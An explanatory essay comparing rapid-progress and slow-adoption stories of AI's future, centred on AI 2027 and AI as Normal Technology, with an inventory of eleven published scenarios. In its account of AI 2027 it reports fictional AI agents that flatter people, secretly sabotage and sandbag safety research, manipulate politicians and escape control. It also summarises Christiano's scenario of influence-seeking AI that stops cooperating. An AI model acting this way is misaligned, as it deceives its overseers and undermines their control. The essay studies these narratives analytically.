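# Why stories of rapid AI progress dominate writing about AI's future

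## What is the difference between a pace-driven and a diffusion-led story of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a text or writing a computer program. Writers often present their views of AI's future through a scenario, which describes a possible or likely course of events but is not necessarily a prediction. A scenario set is a group of scenarios published together to cover a range of outcomes.

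In a pace-driven story of AI, the growth of capabilities causes the main events, while in a diffusion-led story the main events depend on how people, firms and institutions adopt AI and adapt to it. Pace here means the speed at which AI systems gain capabilities, and diffusion means the spread of a technology into use, including the changes in habits, organisations and law that use requires. Two texts from April 2025 illustrate the contrast.

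### Two texts from April 2025

The pace-driven example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. It follows a fictional company that uses AI to do AI research. An intelligence explosion drives the story, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so its own improvement. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027. AI overtakes the best human coders at AI research in March 2027, and by December it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. These advances lead to espionage, job losses and a political crisis.

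The diffusion-led example, *AI as Normal Technology*, appeared two weeks later. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's and a growing share of human work consists of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities. They also chose not to write it as a dated scenario, so the essay has very little plot.

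The year in a scenario is easy to mistake for its authors' central forecast. A forecast has a modal year, the most likely year for the event, and a median year, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance of falling in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is 2027, but the median year is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project stated in a note added to its scenario that 2027 had been the authors' modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

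The scenario also has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Both start from roughly the same premises, so they cover different outcomes of the research speed-up and leave out futures without one. A set of scenarios meant to cover the range of possible speeds of progress would have to include those futures.

### Four stages between a method and its effect

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread, and place four stages between a new AI method and its effect on society. Their labels for the stages vary slightly between texts. The table follows the version in slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference, and adds detail on the speed limits from the essay. Both the slides and the essay are titled *AI as Normal Technology*. "Diffusion", as defined above, covers the last two rows.

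| Stage | What happens | Example | Where progress shows | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that give AI new capabilities | Large language models, which learn from text to produce text | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | Companies turn capabilities into usable products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | Capable systems are often unreliable |
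| Early adoption | People start using the products and learn what they are good for | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time; some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Firms, industries and laws change to suit the technology | Software made to measure for each user | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

A system can do well at one stage and fail at the next. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but that is a benchmark result, and a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. The essay's more telling example is a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs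 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in practice it relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to supply.

Early in a technology's adoption, people who have access to it may still use it little. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan gave another example in a 2025 conversation that O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wrote up. About a year after OpenAI began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. These figures are now old and are a poor guide to present use.

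On this account, adaptation takes longest, and electricity is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners who only switched to electric power became little more efficient. The gains came once they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and then hired and trained workers differently. Narayanan gives business software as the equivalent for AI. Today a software company writes one program, and thousands of client firms adapt their work to it. If AI could write complex software on request, developers could work with each client to build what that team needs. He thinks this change would take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how quickly the models improve.

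Later stages of the chain also influence earlier ones, because developers learn from use. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but they practiced on roads, where mistakes kill people, and the process took more than two decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on both texts, traces their disagreement to the role of this real-world feedback. In one text, superintelligence comes out of a research lab working in relative isolation, while in the other, each advance has to wait for lessons from the field.

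### Two questions, with linked answers

The four stages imply that impact can be slow even while capabilities advance fast. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", but readers have not always noticed this. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found it disappointing, interest in the essay surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this strange, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. By the same logic, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about their argument.

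Kokotajlo's own record also suggests that predicting AI capabilities and predicting their social effects may be different skills. In 2021 he wrote a scenario that ran up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its technical predictions eerily accurate, but they say its predictions about social effects were not even in the right direction overall, and they report that he conceded this. The evidence is weak because it comes from one forecaster, judged by people who disagree with him.

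The answers to the two questions affect each other. Workplaces had to reorganize around earlier technologies, but *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that a sufficiently flexible AI would fit into the workplace as it is. Firms or countries that adopt quickly might also drive out the cautious ones. In either case, fast progress would shorten diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves. The two stories also differ on where the important events happen. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, whereas most of what matters in *AI 2027* happens inside the company that builds it, before the public has access to the systems. If a developer can set off large events as the main user of its own AI, slow adoption elsewhere offers less protection than the history of electricity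 suggests.

A story can be classed by whether the speed of AI progress or the speed of adoption causes its events. A simple test is to change one speed and see how much of the plot remains. Adoption is sometimes slow in *AI 2027*, where AI assistants struggle to find wide use in 2025 and procurement rules delay the US Department of Defense in late 2026. Doubling those delays would hardly change the plot, but holding the progress multiplier at 1 would remove it, so the scenario is pace-driven.

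Whether a story is pace-driven or diffusion-led doesn't depend on how soon it is set or whether it ends well. A story about an intelligence explosion in 2060 would still be pace-driven. A story in which AI stops improving tomorrow and employers spend the next two years reorganising every office around existing AI would be diffusion-led, and also alarming. Many stories will mix the two, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that blending the two outlooks tends to produce an inconsistent one.

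### How an expectation drops out of sight

A reader who knows many pace-driven stories and few diffusion-led ones can safely conclude that informed people mostly expect the former only if both kinds of expectation were equally likely to reach the reader. Otherwise there is a selection effect, meaning that the stories the reader sees differ from the expectations people hold because of how those stories were selected. An expectation about AI becomes a well-known story only if somebody holds it, writes it down and publishes it, and other people then pass it on and remember it.

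After the essay came out, Narayanan and Kapoor talked to people in charge of AI strategy in various industries and found that many already expected AI to change work over decades because organisations change slowly. They describe this outlook as widely shared but implicit, which means that it often goes unwritten. Writing it down does not make it a story, either. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* discusses the possibility of an "intelligence age" with sustained double-digit economic growth, and includes a guess that the transition will take decades. The guess is one sentence in an argument about economic history, with no events to retell.

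*AI as Normal Technology* got further. Its authors had a publisher because the Knight Institute was holding a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. Others passed it on, and three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed it at length within a single month. It may also be remembered, since a reviewer on the legal site Jotwell predicts that the title will last as a catchphrase. So a diffusion-led view can get through all five steps, at least as an argument with a memorable name. It is less clear whether one can do so as a story.

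Small advantages at each step multiply into a large one. Suppose that equal numbers of people hold pace-driven and diffusion-led expectations, and that a pace-driven expectation is 1.5 times as likely to survive each of the four steps that follow. It is then 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about five, times as likely to become a widely read story. This figure is the selection ratio. The 1.5 is made up, but the ratio reaches five here without anyone having to exaggerate or mislead.

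### Three claims to test separately

The complaint that writing about AI's future is lopsided runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Critics of fast AI stories tend to treat it as obvious that these stories dominate. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) describe a "speculative non-fiction" full of sweeping visions of transformation, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the superintelligence outlook currently dominates the discussion. Both pairs are arguing against that outlook, so their impressions are weaker evidence than a count would be. The result of a count could also depend on whether it measured published scenarios or their readers.

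Another claim is that fast stories dominate for reasons other than likelihood. This could be false even if fast stories do dominate. If most people who study AI closely expect rapid progress, the number of fast stories may simply reflect what they believe. Reasons other than likelihood can also favour slow stories. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, attributes the essay's continuing popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true.

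The last claim is that diffusion-led futures are missing because they are hard to tell as stories. There are several more mundane explanations. Few people may firmly expect such futures, those who do may see no use in writing stories about them, or nobody may pay for those stories. These futures may also be in print already, in essays and economic papers that people don't count as stories. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers can look for attempts to tell a diffusion-led future as a story and check whether each one was badly told or was a decent story that few people read.

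## Do rapid-progress stories really dominate published AI futures?

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI scenarios that sorts them by what drives their events. The nearest thing is *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review of 59 research papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The papers came from a search of the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a computer science society, for articles from January 2015 to January 2025. That search could not find blog posts or government reports, where most of the well-known AI scenarios appeared. Studies of AI news are a poor substitute because they usually sort articles by topic or tone, and an enthusiastic article can describe either fast or slow progress.

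In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) assess and compare ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They do not count stories. Language models wrote most of the text, and human researchers directed and checked it.

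### Eleven published scenarios

A small inventory of eleven texts gives a rough first answer. A text qualifies if it is in English, appeared between 2021 and September 2026, is mainly about AI, and describes one or more courses of events over a stated period. The last condition excludes *AI as Normal Technology*, which has no dated events. The sample is not random. All eleven texts are fairly prominent, and prominent texts are easier to find, so the inventory represents well-known scenarios better than it represents all existing ones.

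Six of the texts are single stories. Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. In February 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years", and the blogger L Rudolf L published "A History of the Future, 2025–2040". *AI 2027* followed in April, as did "Slopworld 2035" by the blogger titotal. The most recent, from July 2026, is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A".

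The other five are scenario sets. Two come from public bodies. The UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The other three are the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026); *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels; and *AI Pathways*, by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

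| Title | Date | Author | Form | Years covered | What drives events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What 2026 Looks Like | 2021 | Kokotajlo | Single story | Up to 2026 | Mixed: bigger models and better methods, but also the incentives of institutions |
| How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years | February 2025 | Clymer | Single story | About two years | Pace: AI improves itself and escapes control |
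| A History of the Future, 2025–2040 | February 2025 | L Rudolf L | Single story | 2025–2040 | Mixed: growing capabilities and their effects on the economy and politics |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Single story, two endings | Mainly 2025–2027 | Pace: AI automates AI research |
| Slopworld 2035 | April 2025 | titotal | Single story | Up to 2035 | Diffusion: widespread use of mediocre AI |
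| AI 2040: Plan A | July 2026 | AI Futures Project | Single story | 2026–2040 | Pace, which governments hold back |
| The future of AI | 2025 | Centre for Future Generations | Set of five, two endings each | 2025 to the early 2030s | Pace, and how many developers lead |
| AI Pathways | 2025 | Foresight Institute | Set of two | Into the 2030s | Mostly diffusion: which kinds of AI people build and use |
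| Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030 | February 2026 | Hobbs and colleagues | Set of four | Up to 2030 | Pace |
| Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy | 2026 | World Economic Forum | Set of four | Up to 2030 | Pace, and the skills of workers |
| AI Scenarios 2030 | June 2026 | Government Office for Science | Set of five | Up to 2030 | Pace, adoption and four other uncertainties |

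### Single stories lean towards pace

Three of the six single stories are clearly pace-driven, two are mixed, and only "Slopworld 2035" is diffusion-led. Both mixed stories need capabilities to keep growing, so a stricter reader could call them pace-driven, making the count five to one. But Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote three of the six. If each author or team counts only once, with *AI 2027* representing Kokotajlo's work, two stories are pace-driven, one is mixed and one is diffusion-led. Pace-driven stories still outnumber diffusion-led ones, though one more diffusion-led story would make them equal.

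Many of the people who write such stories also read and encourage each other. In June 2021, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited readers of the online forum LessWrong to write "plausible future histories", criticise each other's drafts and revise them. One later commenter wrote that "What 2026 Looks Like" had inspired him and asked how to get started. Another posted an "alternate history" of 2025–2040 that drew partly on L Rudolf L's story.

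The invitation did not ask for fast futures, and at least one reply described a slow one. In a few paragraphs, Donald Hobson imagined AI that produces irresistible ideologies on demand. Ideologues crowd real researchers out of universities, chipmaking declines, and technology stagnates for many years until the culture recovers. People's reactions to the AI cause most of these events, and AI progress goes into reverse. The sketch is in a comment thread and is unlikely to appear on any list of famous AI stories. If many like it exist, fast futures would make up a smaller share of all posted stories than of well-known ones.

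After *AI 2027* came out, a reader named Yitzi wrote a slower version, in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The AI Futures Project welcomed it as the kind of response it had hoped for. Yitzi's version is still pace-driven, because the obstacles affect the story by slowing the growth of computing power.

*AI 2040* is the hardest of the six to classify. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, so it describes what its authors think should happen rather than what they expect. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the US and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the plot in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips,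 track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and spend years using it to research how to make more powerful AI safe.

On balance, this story is pace-driven, although institutions influence its plot much more than they influence the plot of *AI 2027*. The two governments make their deal only because capabilities are growing dangerously fast, so there would be no story without that growth. Slower adoption by firms would shrink the economic boom of the mid-2030s but leave the deal and the pause in place.

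It is also slow only by comparison with *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI brings double-digit and even triple-digit annual economic growth, and a yearly payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. An intelligence explosion begins soon after the governments hand some of their powers to AI in 2040. Alexander, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, writes that this timing is "just for narrative flow". He would let the AIs wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure that the next step was safe.

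### How institutions build a set

Someone writing a single story has to choose one speed of AI progress. People writing a set of stories usually choose the uncertainties first, which should leave room for slow progress, but whether it does depends on which uncertainties they choose and which combinations they discard.

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It began with five "critical uncertainties", very important factors that are hard to predict: AI capability, access to AI, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one, the team described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and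 the team wrote these up as narratives.

The office kept this framework for the 2026 edition but rewrote all the scenarios. It also made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI is different from how AI affects employment. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than 2026 systems, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

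AI progress slows in two of the office's five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". Both score 1 for capability, but adoption is 1 in Slow Burn and about 3 in Open Frontier, where AI displaces far more workers. That difference must come from adoption, access to models and the other uncertainties, since capability is the same. In two faster scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while firms push them out in Transformation Economy. Diffusion drives much of what happens in these four scenarios, even though the office groups them by the speed of AI progress.

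However, none of the five scenarios in the 2026 edition pairs high capability with limited adoption, although eight of the original 32 combinations must have done so. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of future, in which advanced AI spreads slowly, as their median outcome. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed higher capability would drive higher adoption, and that organisational, legal and cultural barriers could prove this wrong. It also excluded any action by the UK government so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. This suits the purpose, but it leaves out new British regulation, which could slow adoption.

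The Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios from nine factors, chosen from an initial 25 because it judged them relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of each other. They include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest, and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. If each factor is a yes-or-no question, there are 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. After feedback from 20 experts, it settled on five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several lead.

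The team dropped "Quick AI uptake", the factor closest to adoption, when it cut the list from 25 factors to nine. It reasoned that the number of users depends heavily on what AI can do and on competition between developers, so uptake was a result and not a separate cause. It dropped job losses for similar reasons. But whether adoption follows from capability is one of the main disagreements between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, and the team settled it before anyone wrote a story. Keeping the uptake factor might not have helped much, since the team defined quick uptake as more than a billion weekly users, and the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use AI.

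The centre considered policy relevance as well as likelihood when it chose combinations. It left out futures in which powerful open models (ones that anyone can download) circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and warn against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. This is reasonable advice for emergency planning, but a set of scenarios chosen this way will contain more dramatic futures than a set that aims to reflect what is likely.

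"Plateau", the slowest of the centre's five scenarios, includes slow adoption. Firms take years to build AI into complex work because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. But the pace of AI progress still drives the main events. Developers run out of good training data, AI improves less and less, and investors lose interest. The centre also says it deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and changes in particular industries, which a story driven by adoption would need.

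Hobbs and colleagues distinguish their four scenarios only by the speed of AI progress. By 2030, progress has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated, and they conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of these. Half of the scenarios are therefore slow. They don't vary the speed of adoption because they set out to study what AI will be able to do.

The World Economic Forum comes closer to filling the gap. It builds four futures for jobs in 2030 from two variables, how fast AI advances and how well workers' skills develop. If each variable has two possible outcomes, one of the four futures must combine rapidly advancing AI with workers who are not ready to use it. Including a variable about workers is enough to produce that future, even if the Forum considers it unlikely.

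The Foresight Institute argues that discussion tends to centre on a few futures, often with AGI, short timelines or centralised control. To correct this imbalance, it wrote scenarios for two other futures that people mention but rarely explore in detail. In one, society gets many of the benefits of AGI from powerful tools that have little independence. In the other, decentralised groups use AI mainly to coordinate and to defend themselves. Because the institute chose these futures for balance, the scenarios are weak evidence of what authors write without that aim.

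Fast futures do not dominate the sets. Progress is slow or gradual in about eight of the 20 scenarios across the five sets. The Government Office for Science, the Centre for Future Generations and the OECD each have two of these, and so does the World Economic Forum if each of its variables has a high and a low end. Diffusion-led futures are much rarer than slow ones, because most of the makers treated capability as the main variable and adoption as a result of it.

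The sets also draw on the single stories. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, took early ideas from "What 2026 Looks Like" and used computing projections from *AI 2027* as a benchmark. Hobbs and Docherty of the OECD contributed to the Centre's work too. The eleven texts therefore represent fewer than eleven independent judgements about what matters in AI's future.

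### One story has most of the known audience

The imbalance is greatest in audience figures. By the AI Futures Project's own count, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. A video about the scenario by 80,000 Hours (2025), a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes videos about the risks of AI, then reached far more people. The nonprofit had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing time. The average view lasted just over nine minutes, or 29% of the video's length, so many viewers saw only part of it.

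There are no comparable numbers for *AI as Normal Technology*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay the most influential thing either of them had done, but they give no readership figures. They list coverage in the *Economist*, the *New Yorker* and *MIT Technology Review*, besides the opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, and describe their essay and *AI 2027* as the two most widely discussed frameworks for thinking about AI's future. The British magazine *Prospect* called the essay important "if much less hyped". Journalists and people who work on policy may have paid the two texts fairly similar attention, and the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* had writers of both as guests.

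Money and promotion may explain part of the difference in mass audience. 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on the *AI 2027* video, including staff time, and announced it in a newsletter to 500,000 people. Its next long video was about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". That video cost slightly more and drew 2.7 million views, although it had been out for three months less, so the channel could attract millions of viewers without a scenario of the future. A fair comparison would need a video of *AI as Normal Technology* with the same budget and presenter.

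Production quality is probably not the whole explanation, because other people's videos about *AI 2027* also did well. 80,000 Hours mentions a BBC World Service video that did unusually well for the broadcaster, and another that did about eight times as well as its maker's average. But it cites these as examples of success and mentions none that failed.

Scenario sets have a different kind of audience. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the UK government have used its earlier set to test policies and that demand is regular. It gives no numbers, but a few officials with power over policy may matter more than many viewers.

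No diffusion-led text is known to have come close to *AI 2027*'s reach among the general public. But almost all the available figures are for that one scenario. Without similar figures for Clymer's story or "Slopworld 2035", it is unclear whether pace-driven stories as a class attract more attention than diffusion-led ones.

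## What does rapid progress give a storyteller that slow diffusion does not?

A conventional plot has a protagonist, an opponent, a deadline, a turning point and a resolution. Many good stories lack one or two of these, but a writer whose subject supplies all five has most of a plot already. *AI 2027* has all five:

| What a plot needs | What supplies it in *AI 2027* | When |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, and the numbered AI agents it builds | Throughout |
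| Opponent | China and its leading company, DeepCent; later also Agent-4, which works against OpenBrain | From 2026; from September 2027 |
| Deadline | DeepCent is only two months behind | From August 2027 |
| Turning point | A leaked memo and a committee vote | October 2027 |
| Resolution | AI kills almost everyone, or humans stay in control | 2030 in the "race" ending |

### How the plot works

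*AI 2027* identifies its humans by role, such as the President, the CEO or a whistleblower, rather than by name. The AI agents are the closest thing it has to characters. Agent-1 resembles a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management, and Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear. Agent-4 secretly sabotages research that might expose it, and in the race ending Agent-5 wins over politicians by trading favours. The numbers in the agents' names let readers follow the technical progress without understanding it.

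In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, early in 2027. China had been well behind, and the theft gives the story a deadline by shrinking OpenBrain's lead. With a larger lead, OpenBrain could have stopped when its own AI began to look dangerous.

The first signs of danger are technical. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if the intact system had been holding back. OpenBrain's human safety researchers describe this and other warning signs in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4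 to slow down, so humanity's fate depends on whether two members change their votes.

By its own account, the AI Futures Project arrived at these elements by asking what would happen next, not by looking for dramatic effect. It says it wrote one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, and started over many times. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explains why the scenario has only one leading company. When the team began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed the future would look similar. By the time they were about to publish, the race seemed closer, but they left the single leader in place because changing it would have affected the whole scenario. The protagonist therefore began as a forecast and stayed partly because the story was hard to revise. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When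 Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) later gave OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind.

Some of the drama came from deliberate storytelling. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the AI Futures Project jokes that "the fun parts of the story are his". The slowdown ending also departed from the usual method because the authors were aiming for a good outcome, and they found it harder to write than the race ending. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a version in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but could not find a realistic way for the US and China to wait that long. The fast pace of that ending may therefore reflect what the authors consider plausible more than what makes a good story.

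### A hospital group over fifteen years

Diffusion is much harder to fit into the same plot. In an invented example, a group of ten hospitals adopts AI between 2026 and 2041. In the first few years, its doctors use software that writes up their conversations with patients. The group then buys a tool that looks for tumours in scans, but its lawyers and insurer spend a year arguing over who pays if the tool misses one. Radiologists keep checking every scan until 2036, when a regulator allows them to check only a sample. The group then trains fewer radiologists and hires more nurses to visit patients at home. By 2041 its patients are less likely to die of cancer than in 2026, but only a statistician could estimate how much of the improvement is due to AI.

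Nobody controls this process for long enough to be its protagonist. A writer could follow one radiologist for all 15 years, but she would mostly be reacting to decisions by insurers, regulators and software companies. There is no real opponent either, because the lawyers, the insurer and the radiologists all have sensible reasons to be careful. A writer who made one of them a villain would mislead readers about the cause of the delay, since replacing that person would save a few months at most.

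Delay causes harm, because some patients die of tumours that the tool would have found. But the harm is about the same every month, so there is no deadline for acting. The regulator's decision in 2036 comes closest to a turning point, yet it follows years of studies, and a different official would probably have reached the same conclusion a year earlier or later. The story also has no resolution, because adoption is still under way in 2041, an arbitrary point at which the writer stops.

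Single episodes can still be dramatic. If the tool misses a tumour in a young mother and her family sues, the writer gains an opponent, a court date and a verdict. But the story is then about an accident, with most of the 15 years as background. It could also mislead readers about a tool that saves lives on average.

Speed alone would not solve all these problems. If the hospitals made the same changes in 18 months, the story would have urgency and probably a crisis, but responsibility would still be spread over thousands of people. The protagonist, the opponent and the decisive vote in *AI 2027* depend on a few people controlling the most powerful AI. A writer can combine concentrated power with slow progress, for example in a story about a secretive laboratory that takes 40 years to build a superintelligence. Stories of an intelligence explosion usually have both speed and concentrated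 power, because a small lead can quickly become a large one when AI improves itself. In *AI 2027*, both governments fear that a slight advantage in AI will soon become a decisive military advantage.

### News, slow harm and the history of technology

*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) describes a similar difficulty in news reporting. It proposes 12 factors that make an event more likely to become news. One is "frequency", the time an event takes to unfold and acquire meaning. A murder can happen between two issues of a daily newspaper. Building a dam takes years, so newspapers may report only the opening ceremony. Other factors favour bad news, powerful countries and people, and events that readers can attribute to individuals.

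The leak in *AI 2027*, which becomes a newspaper headline in the story, fits nearly all of these factors, while a hospital's negotiations with its insurer fit almost none. However, Galtung and Ruge did not test the claim about frequency in their study of how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Scenario writers also have more freedom than journalists, since they can cover a decade in one sentence. News values probably affect them indirectly, because news coverage provides plenty of material about model launches and resignations and very little about how hospitals buy software.

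In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Rob Nixon (2011) uses "slow violence" for harm that happens gradually and out of sight, such as the effects of toxic waste or climate change. This harm is hard to depict and produces no single spectacular event, and people often do not think of it as violence. Nixon attributes its neglect not only to its slowness but also to the fact that many of the victims are poor and have little influence over what the media cover. If AI gradually made work worse for people with little influence, their story might go untold for the same reason, even if it would make a good plot.

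Nixon's argument covers harm, but much of what happens in the hospital example is good, and gradual benefits may be even harder to show. A patient whose tumour the tool finds early cannot know whether a radiologist would have found it anyway. A writer can show her recovering, but not the death that the tool prevented.

Historians of technology don't face the time pressure that journalists do, but David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that they also pay too much attention to inventions and too little to the technologies people use. Histories associate steam power with the Industrial Revolution, for example, but steam was more important in 1900 than in 1800. A history of new weapons will also include little about the horses that the German army relied on in the Second World War.

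Historians may prefer to write about invention because an invention often has an inventor and a date, whereas its use involves millions of people over many decades. But they may simply think that inventions matter more, or equate technology with whatever is new. Edgerton's evidence shows that the preference extends beyond journalism and AI, but not how much of it comes from the difficulty of telling stories about use. His own book is a history of use, so writing one is at least possible.

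### Agents and processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a related complaint in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He argues that writing on AI risk concentrates on agents, such as one AI system with dangerous goals, and neglects processes that would lead to the same outcome whichever agents took part. In his main example, the "production web", companies gradually automate their management and production, and competition pushes them all in the same direction. They trade more and more with each other and give less attention to what people need, until they use up resources that humans need to survive. No company intends this, and replacing any one of them would not prevent it.

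The same replacement would ruin the plot of *AI 2027*. If Agent-4 were trustworthy, there would be no memo or leak, and the race ending would not lead to extinction in the same way. Critch also describes a fast process with no villain, a "flash war" in which automated military systems escalate a conflict too quickly for people to stop it. His distinction is therefore different from the one between fast and slow, and his complaint concerns the part of the storyteller's advantage that comes from concentrated power rather than from speed.

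Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes both a sudden and a gradual failure. In the sudden one, AI systems that have learned to seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis, and people cannot regain control. In the gradual one, AI helps people pursue goals that are easy to measure at the expense of goals that aren't. For instance, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make people safer. As institutions rely more on these systems, people slowly lose their ability to steer society.

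Christiano suggests that in the gradual case there may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong. A writer could improve the plot by adding a leaked memo or a decisive vote, but that would remove the main point, which is that no such moment comes. Better writing therefore cannot easily turn some diffusion-led futures into good stories, although the problem is smaller when people in the story notice the changes and argue about them.

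### What films do with AI

Films show how storytellers treat AI when they do not have to make a forecast. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal, Drage and colleagues (2023) examined 142 influential films featuring AI, released between 1920 and 2020, and identified 116 characters who work on AI. The study focused mainly on how few of these characters were women (8%), but films also often give AI an individual maker, which is more relevant here. Real AI systems come from large teams, but a single scientist is easier to write and cast. Films about almost any subject also favor individuals over teams, so this is weak evidence that slow futures pose a special problem for storytellers.

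*The Six Scenario Archetypes Framework* (Fergnani and Song, 2020) sorts the futures in 140 science fiction films into six types of society, such as "Growth & Decay" and "Wasteworlds". The types do not show how quickly those societies changed. A film can open long after a slow change has finished and tell a quick story about a few people living with the results, so slow change may often be a film's setting but rarely its plot.

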